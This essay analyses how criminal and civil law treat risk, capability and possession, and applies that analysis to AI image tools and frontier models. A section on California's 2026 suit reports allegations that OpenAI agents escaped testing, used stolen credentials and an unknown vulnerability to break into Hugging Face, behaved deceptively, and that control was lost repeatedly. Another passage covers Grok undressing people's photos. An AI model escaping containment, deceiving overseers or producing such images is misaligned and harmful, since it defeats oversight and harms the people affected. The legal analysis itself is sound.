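Assault is the closest of these offences to an actual injury. In English law, you assault someone if you intentionally or recklessly make them expect immediate unlawful force, even if you never touch them. Shooter didn't assault Target in this sense, because she was asleep and expected nothing. If she had woken and seen him pointing the revolver at her, he would have assaulted her, even if it had been a toy.

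Assault therefore depends on what the victim expects, so the ability to hurt someone isn't enough. A boxer waiting at a bus stop doesn't assault the people in the queue just because he could knock them out. The neighbour with the image tool is even further from committing assault, because a fake picture isn't force.

A threat can be criminal even if it is about the distant future, but somebody has to communicate it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech but not "true threats", which are serious expressions of an intention to commit unlawful violence. The speaker doesn't have to intend to carry out the threat.

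In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court considered what the speaker of a threat has to know. The case was about online messages that Billy Counterman had sent to the musician Coles Whalen, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Counterman v. Colorado*. He was sentenced to four and a half years for stalking. Howe reports in *Justices throw out Colorado man’s stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* that the justices threw out the conviction by seven votes to two because the state courts had considered only whether a reasonable person would see the messages as threats of violence.

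According to Willamette Law Online's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must also show that the speaker had some understanding that his statements were threatening. Recklessness is enough, meaning that the speaker knew there was a substantial risk that people would take his words as a threat of violence and spoke anyway. The Court accepted that this would make some threats harder to prosecute. UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* explains that the justices wanted to avoid scaring people out of saying things they have a right to say. The Court sent the case back to Colorado without finding Counterman innocent.

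The woman's neighbour has never mentioned his image tool to her, so he has threatened nobody. If he told her that he would send a fake picture to her employer, this would not be a true threat in the American sense, because it isn't about violence, but he might well be guilty of another offence. In England and Wales it is an offence to threaten to share an intimate image of someone, including a fake one. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the image exists, so he could commit this offence even if he had no image tool.

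Much the same is true when an AI company announces that its general model could help someone carry out an attack. The company may know that the announcement will frighten people, but it isn't expressing an intention to hurt them.

### Attempts

An attempt doesn't require anyone to be afraid. Someone who puts poison in your coffee has attempted to murder you even if you spill it and never find out. But the prosecutor has to prove that he intended the crime and had gone far enough toward committing it.

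Many American states follow the Model Penal Code, a set of proposed criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a person has gone far enough to be guilty of an attempt once they take a "substantial step" toward a crime they plan to commit. The legal commentary *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* calls this a significant departure from older law, under which courts looked at how much the person still had to do rather than at what they had already done. In England, by contrast, the person must have gone beyond mere preparation.

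Having a tool can count as a substantial step toward a crime. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong lists the Code's examples, which include lying in wait for the victim and possessing materials specially designed for unlawful use. Even then, the step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. The neighbour has no such purpose, so he isn't attempting a crime, however obvious his app's intended use is. Where making the picture is a crime, a student who uploads a classmate's photograph and is blocked by a filter has probably attempted it. Shooter probably did not attempt murder if he was playing for the thrill and hoped that Target would live.

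Suppliers rarely intend to commit the crime themselves, but helping can also be an offence. In English law, the Serious Crime Act 2007 forbids doing something capable of helping an offence if you believe that someone will commit the offence and that your act will help. You are guilty even if nobody commits it. The maker of a "nudify" app who expects customers to break the law seems to meet this test. A company that releases a general model may believe only that someone might misuse it, which isn't enough.

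### Endangering people

Shooter is clearly guilty of reckless endangerment. The Model Penal Code makes it an offence to recklessly do something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* has the same wording. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20* requires conduct that creates a substantial risk of serious physical injury. The offence doesn't require that anyone be afraid or that the offender want to hurt anyone. English law has no general offence of this kind, only specific ones such as dangerous driving.

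The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005), contrasts endangering people with attacking them. An attacker intends to harm his victim, so he has failed if no harm follows. Someone who merely endangers others, such as a driver speeding to a meeting, has a different aim and may be relieved that nobody got hurt. His fault is that he doesn't care enough about the people he puts at risk.

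Duff also says that we endanger people by what we do or fail to do, and that being dangerous isn't enough. A man with a violent temper may be likely to hurt someone, but he endangers others only when he starts to act on it. By the same reasoning, a developer that keeps a dangerous model on a secure server isn't endangering anyone simply because the model exists, but it might endanger people by releasing the model or guarding it carelessly.

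The law can forbid conduct that endangers someone, and also conduct that only risks doing so. *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall, 2015) describes someone who drives around a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If another car is coming, he endangers its driver even if they miss each other. If the road is empty, he endangers nobody, but he has still driven dangerously because he took the risk that someone would be there. The words "may place" in the Model Penal Code cover both cases. German law treats them as different offences when the driver is drunk, with up to five years in prison if he endangers someone and up to one year if he doesn't.

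The 2011 article *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* goes further, arguing that we can't make sense of most endangerment offences, including most of those modelled on the Code, if we think of risks as probabilities. This resembles the earlier problem about Shooter's revolver. Once the cylinder has stopped, an ideal reasoner might know that Target will survive, but no court would acquit Shooter for that reason.

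The Code's offence of reckless endangerment fits the general model better than the image tool. A fake sexual picture can badly damage a person's life, but it doesn't normally put her in danger of death or serious bodily injury, so supplying the tool isn't reckless endangerment even if thousands of people misuse it. An attack with the general model's help could kill a great many people. But under the Code, a person is reckless only if he consciously disregards a risk that is both substantial and unjustifiable. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a small chance of an enormous disaster counts as a substantial risk, and that the model's benefits don't justify it. The company's lawyers would also argue that the attacker, not the company, put people in danger.

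Even when the law punishes people for creating risks, it often punishes them much more if the harm happens. In England, careless driving that hurts nobody leads at most to a fine and points on the driver's licence or a driving ban, but if somebody dies, the driver can go to prison for up to five years. Two drivers who made the same mistake may therefore face very different punishments because of luck. Duff, in *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, thinks it is appropriate to punish dangerous conduct more severely when it causes a death, but that the difference should be much smaller than in English law.

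### Possessing something dangerous

A possession offence requires no victim or attempted crime, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger. Some possession offences require a criminal purpose. The Model Penal Code, for example, makes it an offence to have an instrument of crime, such as a burglar's tools, if you mean to use it criminally. Others require the person to justify the possession. In Britain, an act of 1883 makes someone who has explosives in suspicious circumstances guilty unless he can show that he has them for a lawful purpose.

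The strictest possession offences require very little beyond having the object. In England it is a crime to have most kinds of gun without a certificate, and you can be guilty even if you honestly thought your gun was an exempt antique. Such offences are the closest criminal law comes to convicting someone just for being able to cause harm.

A law against possessing something dangerous has to specify in advance which objects it covers. Owning an image tool is not a crime unless a law covers tools of that kind, and both Britain and the EU have recently turned to regulating the tools themselves. A general model that could help an attacker is much harder to define, because the same model also writes code and answers homework questions. The nearest existing offence may be in Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it a crime to possess, without a reasonable excuse, a document likely to be useful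 to someone preparing an act of terrorism. A downloaded model might contain much the same information as such a document, but a good university library also contains it.

### Punishing people for what others might do

Suppose a woman keeps an unlicensed shotgun in a steel safe. She would never hurt anyone, nobody else can get at the gun, and she knows both of these things. It isn't obvious why the state should punish her.

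Duff and Marshall think that people often confuse two principles, both called "the harm principle". Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, we have good reason to criminalize conduct that wrongfully causes harm or creates a danger of it. Under the Harm Prevention Principle, we have good reason to criminalize conduct if doing so would efficiently prevent harm. The first gives us no reason to punish the woman with the shotgun, because her conduct is harmless and safe. The second may well give us one, since a law with no exceptions is easier to enforce and probably keeps guns away from less careful people.

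Andreas von Hirsch examined cases like this in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996). He called some harms "remote" from the conduct that the state wants to punish, and Duff and Marshall discuss three ways a harm can be remote. Driving over the alcohol limit is dangerous for most people but perhaps not for everyone. Throwing rubbish into a river may threaten people's health only if many others do it too. Some conduct leads to harm only if someone else later chooses to do something harmful.

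Duff and Marshall's example of the last kind is a man who leaves a gun and its ammunition in his car, where someone might steal them and shoot somebody. On a view associated with von Hirsch and Andrew Simester, it is fair to hold the owner responsible for the shooting only if he was somehow involved in the thief's crime, for instance by leaving the gun there to help the thief. Otherwise the thief made his own decision, and we would be punishing the owner for what another person might do.

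This worry is strongest when the connection is weak. Baker (2007), in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, criticises laws that punish people merely for influencing other people's criminal choices. Supporters of "broken windows" policing, for example, have wanted to ban quiet begging because it supposedly signals to criminals that nobody is watching the area. But a beggar doesn't give a burglar any means of committing the crime, whereas the man with the gun in his car might supply the murder weapon, and the supplier of an image tool provides nearly everything a misuser needs.

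Duff and Marshall suggest that we might all have a duty to consider how our conduct could help others to cause harm. If so, the owner was wrong to leave his gun in the car whether or not anyone stole it. But people would disagree about what such a duty requires, and a law requiring us to take "reasonable care" not to help criminals wouldn't make clear what we had to do. The state therefore has reason to make specific rules about who may own guns and how they must store them.

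These rules will inevitably apply to some people who are safe. Duff and Marshall defend this by comparing them with the rules of the road. They argue that precise limits work better than urging people to drive safely, because drivers tend to overestimate their own skill, and even conscientious ones don't know exactly how much they can safely drink. We can't exempt everyone who knows he can safely exceed the limits, because overconfident drivers would exempt themselves. We could exempt people who pass an advanced test, but then we would have to require the test, and someone who was safe without it would still be breaking a rule.

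On this view, the woman with the shotgun acts wrongly because citizens ought to obey reasonable rules that protect everyone, not because she puts anyone at risk. That is plausible, but it makes her offence fairly mild, and it is hard to see how that could justify a long prison sentence. Yet English judges must normally give at least five years for possessing certain prohibited guns, including most handguns. A more lenient law could reserve prison for people who mean to use a weapon or fail to keep one safe, and fine the rest.

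Rules that require extra safeguards above a capability threshold would have the same drawback. Some models above the threshold would never hurt anyone, but their developers would still have to pay for the safeguards. This seems easier to accept than imprisoning a harmless gun owner, since the developer usually loses only money and time.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

States face a similar choice between forbidding threats and forbidding possession. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against other states. In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it is ever lawful to use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. Some states argued before the Court that merely having them is an unlawful threat.

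In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice did not accept this as a general rule. The judges agreed that we may be able to infer from a state's possession of nuclear weapons that it is prepared to use them. Deterrence works only if other states believe this. But whether possession amounts to an unlawful threat depends on the use the state has in mind. If it would be illegal to use force in certain circumstances, it is also illegal to threaten it. For example, a state may not threaten to use nuclear weapons to take its neighbour's land. It may declare itself ready to use force in self-defence, provided that the force would be necessary and proportionate and would comply with the UN Charter.

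This makes the legality of deterrence depend on the legality of nuclear war, which the Court did not fully settle. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the opinion, records that the judges found by eleven votes to three that international law contained no comprehensive ban on threatening or using nuclear weapons. They split seven to seven on how the laws of war apply to these weapons, and the President cast the deciding vote. The Court held that using or threatening to use them would generally violate those laws, but that it could not say whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Nuclear states presumably have that case in mind when they defend deterrence.

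The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, clearly forbids possession. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, says that the treaty took effect in 1975 and now has 189 member states. They promise never to develop, produce, acquire or keep biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. A government that secretly kept anthrax shells and sincerely intended never to use them would not be threatening anybody, since nobody would know about the shells, but it would still be violating the Convention.

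The law treats biological weapons more strictly than nuclear weapons mainly because states have agreed to give up only the biological ones. The reason is not that biological weapons are more dangerous, since the Court itself said that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation. The judges observed that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties, each with its own history, and that years of talks had not produced a general ban on nuclear weapons.

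The nuclear powers were unwilling to agree to a ban on possessing nuclear weapons, largely because deterrence requires them to keep the weapons and let everyone know it. Biological weapons are much less useful for deterrence, and the United States had already given them up in 1969. Most other countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so mainly a few states can still legally possess them. A newer treaty, in force since 2021, bans possession altogether, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

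The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but not the ability to make them. It covers germs and toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification, so a country can keep dangerous microbes for vaccine research and employ scientists who would know how to turn them into weapons. The same laboratory could serve either purpose, which makes the ban hard to enforce, especially since the Convention has no inspectors.

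A "nudify" app is more like the anthrax shells, since its maker would struggle to name a peaceful purpose for it. A general model is more like the laboratory, so a ban that depended on the developer's purpose would probably not cover it, while a ban on the ability itself might also prevent much legitimate research.

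## Can anyone sue over a risk that has not come about?

A prosecutor could charge Shooter with reckless endangerment even though Target slept through the game. Target would find it much harder to get compensation from him. Negligence, the branch of private law that deals with carelessness, compensates people only for damage. Whatever philosophers conclude about exposure to risk, courts don't normally count it as damage.

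Courts have practical reasons to make claimants wait. Damages should put a claimant where she would have been without the wrong, so the court needs a loss to measure. Most people who face a risk never suffer the injury, and paying all of them could use up money needed for those who do. Waiting can also help claimants, because they usually have only a few years to sue once the damage has occurred. If breathing in dangerous dust counted as damage, a worker could run out of time long before he fell ill.

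You can sue over some private wrongs even if they caused no damage. For example, you can sue someone who walks across your field without permission and leaves no trace, although you may get only a token sum. A court can also sometimes grant an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before anybody gets hurt. A lot therefore depends on whether the claimant wants money for something that has already happened or protection from something that might.

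### Standing in American federal courts

Anyone who sues in a US federal court must first show "standing". The federal district court in Hawaii explained in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that this requires a concrete injury that affects the claimant personally and is actual or imminent. The claimant must also trace the injury to the defendant and show that the court could provide a remedy.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government intercept foreigners' communications. They expected the government to pick up their own calls and emails to people abroad. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The claimants would be injured only if the government targeted one of their contacts, used this particular law to do it, got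 a special court's approval, succeeded in intercepting something, and caught a conversation with a claimant. Even if each step had an 80% chance of following the one before, the chance of all five happening would be only 33% (0.8⁵).

Some of the claimants had already spent money to avoid surveillance, for instance by flying abroad to talk in person. The Court held that people can't create standing by spending money out of fear of a harm that isn't certainly impending. Otherwise anyone could gain standing by paying for a precaution, though the rule seems harsh on claimants who had really spent the money. In a footnote, the Court conceded that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. In 2014 it said that either a certainly impending harm or a substantial risk was enough, but it didn't say how large a substantial risk has to be.

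The leading case on damages began when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011. The dealer ran a credit check and got an alert that Ramirez's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The dealer wouldn't sell to him, so his wife bought the car. The credit agency TransUnion had produced the alert by comparing only first and last names. Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people, himself included, who had similar alerts in their files.

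Over seven months, TransUnion had sent the files of 1,853 of these people to businesses, but nobody showed that it had sent the other 6,332. A jury awarded every class member the same amount, about $60 million in total, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only the 1,853 could recover damages for the false alerts. The Court reasoned that telling a business that someone may be a terrorist is much like defamation, and it compared the remaining alerts to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer.

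The 6,332 class members also argued that they had been at risk, since TransUnion could have sent their files out at any time. The Court answered with the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. She would normally have no reason to sue. Oberdiek would say that the driver wronged her. But under *TransUnion*, a risk that never materialised doesn't entitle anyone to damages unless it caused some separate harm. The Court left open whether distress would count as such a harm.

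Someone at risk can still ask for an injunction if the harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial. This distinction between damages and injunctions makes sense on the counterfactual account of harm, because a court awarding damages can see that a file was never sent out, while a court considering an injunction doesn't yet know whether it will be.

In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was so speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. TransUnion had sent out 23% of the files in seven months, so a person with an alert arguably faced worse odds than Target did. The majority also doubted that a risk could injure people who didn't know about it, and there was no evidence that the 6,332 knew. The majority's view is plausible if the injury is distress, but it gives a company a reason not to tell people about its mistakes.

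### Asbestos and contaminated water

Michael Buckley removed insulation from pipes at Grand Central Terminal in New York and breathed asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. He had no symptoms, but his experts put his extra risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at between 1% and 5%. He sued his employer for his fear of cancer and for the cost of medical check-ups.

In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected both claims under the federal law on injuries to railroad workers. The law allowed workers to recover for emotional distress after a physical impact, but the Court held that contact with dust that might cause disease only much later was not such an impact. It worried that judges and juries couldn't reliably separate serious fears from trivial ones, and that employers would face unlimited liability.

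Buckley's check-ups would have cost $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200. The Court noted that tens of millions of people might have been exposed to substances that would justify some monitoring. Ten million awards of that size would total $342 billion. The Court added that some workers could already get check-ups through insurance. But it refused only a lump sum and left room for other arrangements, such as a fund that pays for tests as people have them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would have allowed the monitoring claim.

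Some state courts have been more generous. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), chemicals from a town's landfill had contaminated the wells of 339 New Jersey residents. The state's highest court upheld an award of about $8.2 million for medical monitoring. It ruled that a polluter must pay for monitoring when reliable expert evidence shows that it is reasonable and necessary, given how much of the substance people took in, how toxic it is, how serious the possible disease is and how useful an early diagnosis would be. But the court refused to compensate residents for the increased risk itself, which their experts couldn't quantify.

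In 1984, a federal appeals court explained the idea with an imaginary accident. Smith rides a motorbike through a red light and knocks down Jones, who lands on his head and has expensive tests, which find nothing wrong. It seems fair that Smith should pay for the tests. On this reasoning, monitoring costs are downstream effects of a risk, like the head teacher's warning and the photographs the girls took down, and a court can award compensation for them without deciding whether the risk was a harm.

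Michigan's highest court rejected such claims in 2005, and the states remain divided. California allows them but is stricter about claims based on fear. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), its highest court held that people who fear cancer after contact with a toxic substance must normally show that they will more likely than not develop it. Buckley, whose extra risk was 5% at most, would not have met that test.

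### A boy who fell out of a tree

Courts sometimes have to decide what a lost chance is worth. Stephen Hotson, a 13-year-old English boy, injured his hip falling from a tree in 1977. The hospital missed the injury for five days, and he developed a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have become disabled even with prompt treatment, so the judge awarded him a quarter of the full damages for the disability, £11,500 out of £46,000.

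In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned this award. A claimant has to prove that the defendant's negligence more likely than not caused the injury. Either enough blood vessels had survived the fall to save the hip or they hadn't. Since it was 75% likely that they hadn't, the law treated this as certain. The Lords thus saw the boy's prospects much as an ideal reasoner would see Shooter's revolver after the cylinder had stopped, as already settled even though no one knew which way.

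Suppose the hospital makes the same mistake with 100 such boys. All of them become disabled, 75 because of their falls and 25 because of the delay. Under the rule in *Hotson*, the hospital pays nobody for the disability. If it paid each boy for his lost chance, it would pay 100 × £11,500 = £1.15 million, which equals the full loss of the 25 boys it disabled. Most of the money would go to boys whom the hospital hadn't disabled, but the hospital would pay for all the damage it did.

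English law compensates some lost chances. In 1911 a court awarded £100 to a woman who lost her chance of winning a beauty contest because the organiser broke his contract with her. But in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords narrowly refused to compensate a cancer patient for a delay that had reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Massachusetts and some other American states allow claims for a lost chance of recovery, but usually only after the patient has died or suffered the injury. These claims address doubt about what caused a harm, so they wouldn't help someone who is still healthy.

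### Stolen data

If hackers steal your social security number, they may use it next week, in ten years or never. In *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), the law professors Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron argue that courts should treat both the increased risk of identity theft and the anxiety it causes as injuries. They point out that courts already compensate people for anxiety when someone invades their privacy, and sometimes for risk, as in cases about monitoring and lost chances. They propose that courts consider how likely and serious the misuse is, how sensitive the data are, and what precautions a reasonable person would take.

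This would help people who can't wait for proof, since by the time a thief opens a bank account in your name, it may be impossible to tell which company lost your number. It also raises the problem of Vera and Will. If a court awards you damages for the risk and the theft then happens, it has to decide whether to deduct the first award from the second. Courts could probably accept some arbitrariness here, as they do when they set damages for pain.

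Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether people can sue over a risk of future harm. In a 2015 case against the department store Neiman Marcus, hackers might have obtained the details of 350,000 payment cards, and thieves had used about 9,200 of them. The court let the customers sue, reasoning that hackers presumably steal card details to misuse them. In *Beck v. McDonald* (2017), a laptop with patients' records disappeared from a veterans' hospital. The patients alleged that 33% of people affected by such breaches become victims of identity theft. Another appeals court held that the risk wasn't substantial because, even if that were true, more than 66% would suffer no harm.

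The known rate of misuse at the department store was under 3%, so the size of the risk can't explain the difference between the two decisions. The courts seem to have cared more about whether the thief wanted the data, which is clear when someone breaks into a database but not when someone steals a laptop, since the thief may only want the computer.

Since *TransUnion*, claimants have tried to show that a data breach caused them some harm besides the risk of future harm. In 2022 a federal appeals court allowed a woman to sue her former employer after hackers published her data on the dark web, partly because she had suffered distress and spent money protecting herself. Another appeals court held in 2023 that exposing someone's name and social security number to an unauthorised person is itself a concrete injury, because it resembles the long-recognised legal wrong of publicising private facts.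 Neither court needed to accept Solove and Citron's claim that the risk alone is an injury.

### How likely and how near must the harm be?

English lawyers call an order against a feared harm a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears". In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a papermaker sued because he feared that chemical waste heaped beside a river would ruin the water he used. The judge required proof that the danger was imminent and that the damage would be very substantial. He dismissed the case but left the papermaker free to sue again if the danger got closer.

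Waiting is reasonable if the court can still act later, but with a dangerous AI model it may not be able to. Once a developer has published the weights, no injunction can recall every copy, so a judge who waits until an attack is imminent may have nothing useful left to order.

Some judges have let the required probability depend on the size of the harm. In 1981 the highest court of Illinois ordered a company to close a hazardous waste site in the village of Wilsonville and remove the waste, although the chemicals hadn't yet injured anyone. The site lay above an old coal mine, and experts feared that the ground would sink and release the chemicals. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the order and added that the more severe the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be. This is close to a rule about expected harm. It would allow an injunction against the general model on a fairly small chance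 of a catastrophic attack, whereas a court that required the attack to be "certainly impending" could not act on a 1-in-1,000 chance.

A past injury doesn't guarantee an injunction either. Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him until he passed out. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that he could seek damages but not an order restricting chokeholds, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. Someone who faces an imminent danger but hasn't been hurt is in the opposite position.

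Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, asked the federal district court in Hawaii for an injunction to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. The court dismissed the case in September 2025 because the complaint described only what AI "could" or "may" do to Hawaii's jobs, culture and politics, and because these dangers affected Hunt no differently from other residents. The court added that an order against OpenAI would achieve little if other companies could keep offering similar systems.

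The court allowed Hunt to try again. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that Hunt had filed an amended complaint by 9 October, when the judge told OpenAI to respond to the motion. OpenAI then argued that possible future harms were still not an injury, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

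A different problem came up when the news site Raw Story and another publisher asked for an injunction to stop ChatGPT from reproducing their articles without copyright information. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2024) reports that the court thought this unlikely to happen to any of their articles, given how much text OpenAI had used for training. A model could copy someone's work every day even if the chance of it copying any particular publisher's work was remote. Similarly, if an image tool is expected to harm ten out of 100 million people, it will almost certainly harm someone, but no one can show more than a one-in-ten-million risk to herself. Individual lawsuits are poorly suited to such risks, which is one reason to let a public authority sue on everyone's behalf.

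### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco over the July break-in at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's escaped models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The state says about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had got into five customers' datasets.

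The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, deliberately left out safeguards while testing them, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. OpenAI has allegedly admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

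California relies on two laws. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and the state says OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end these practices and hand over any profits from them. It also seeks a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer the company had misled.

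OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI takes the problem seriously and has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones. The point about other labs resembles the argument that helped OpenAI against Hunt, but it seems weaker here because an order to contain OpenAI's agents would remove the danger from those agents, whatever other companies did. The stronger safeguards may matter more, since a court has less reason to order changes that a company has already made.

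The case is still at an early stage, and so far the state has only made allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the filing, mentions no ruling.

### Could California have sued without an incident?

The state probably didn't need a victim to sue. California's courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, and the attorney general can bring an unfair competition case without showing that anyone lost anything. The statute also lets a court stop someone who only "proposes" to compete unfairly. If OpenAI made false promises about its test environments, they were false before any agent escaped. A nuisance claim can also concern harm that hasn't happened yet. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in people's homes, explaining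 that the order was meant to remove a hazard, not to compensate anyone for past harm.

Private groups find it harder to sue. Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Since 2004, private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. Spending of this kind wasn't enough in *Clapper*, but in 2023 California's highest court accepted a similar claim of loss from a doctors' association that had used staff time to fight an insurer's policy.

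The nonprofits rely heavily on warnings by the companies' own executives, but they also cite cyberattacks that have already happened. Florida also asked a judge in September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models, as part of a suit it filed in June over the safety of ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), that request was still pending in mid-November and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims. There is little evidence yet of how a state court would treat a claim based only on a model's capabilities.

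California's complaint also objects to conduct, namely how OpenAI tested powerful models and what it told the public, rather than to capabilities alone. A company that kept the same models properly contained and described its precautions honestly would have a good defense to most of it. Without the break-in, the state would have had to prove that the containment was inadequate before there had been any visible escape. It would also have had little reason to investigate, since it announced its investigation only in September. OpenAI itself says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

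## How do the new laws on AI sexual image tools treat availability?

The EU's ban on AI sexual image tools followed an incident, just as California sued OpenAI only after a break-in. In late 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress the people in them. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes a "deluge" of realistic pictures of women and children with their clothes removed. Someone could reply to a woman's photograph by asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly, where she and anyone she knew could see it.

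The nonprofit AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those were of people who appeared to be women. About 43% of all the images (0.53 × 0.81) therefore showed people who appeared to be women in minimal attire. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The estimate isn't a count of victims, because it includes people in swimwear, some of whom may have agreed to the picture or never existed.

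In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. But Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* reports that this applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The model's abilities were presumably unchanged, and X had restricted only what users in certain countries could get from it. X made this change within a few weeks of the first reports, which suggests that it could have done so before offering the feature. Even so, the study of Grok's targets mentioned earlier found users still sexualising people's pictures in February and March.

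On 12 January, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into whether X met its legal duties to protect users from illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*). X could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. It was still publishing updates on the case in mid-October and has apparently not reached a final decision (Ofcom, 2026). The UK's Information Commissioner is also investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, and the European Commission opened its own case in January.

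Ofcom is mainly asking how X dealt with illegal pictures on its site. Someone who makes a picture with a private app and never posts it may not come under the same rules. The newer laws deal with the tools themselves.

### Tools for making child abuse images

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool for creating sexual abuse images of children. Someone can be guilty even if nobody has ever made an image with the tool. The tool can be a program, a data file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years.

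A person who possesses one of these tools has a defence if they can prove that someone sent it to them unasked and that they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. They also have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Further defences cover the intelligence agencies, Ofcom and people investigating crime. Internet companies aren't liable for unknowingly hosting a customer's tool, provided they remove it promptly once they find out.

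A strict ban on possession makes it harder to find out what these tools can do, because a charity or AI company that wants to test one has to possess it first. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that ministers can permit organisations to hold such tools for purposes like testing. Without that permission, even a careful researcher could commit an offence just by possessing one.

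The offence may not yet apply. On 28 July 2026 the official legislation website still listed section 72 as not in force.

Most possession offences cover physical objects, but section 72 comes close to punishing people for having a capability, whether or not they use it. The offence still depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for, not on everything it can do. People can lawfully keep a general image model on their computers, even if it might be able to produce the same pictures, as long as nobody made or adapted it for that purpose.

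### Nudification tools

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, creates a separate offence of making, adapting or supplying something "for use as" a generator of fake intimate pictures of adults. The court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant had done this. The maximum sentence is three years.

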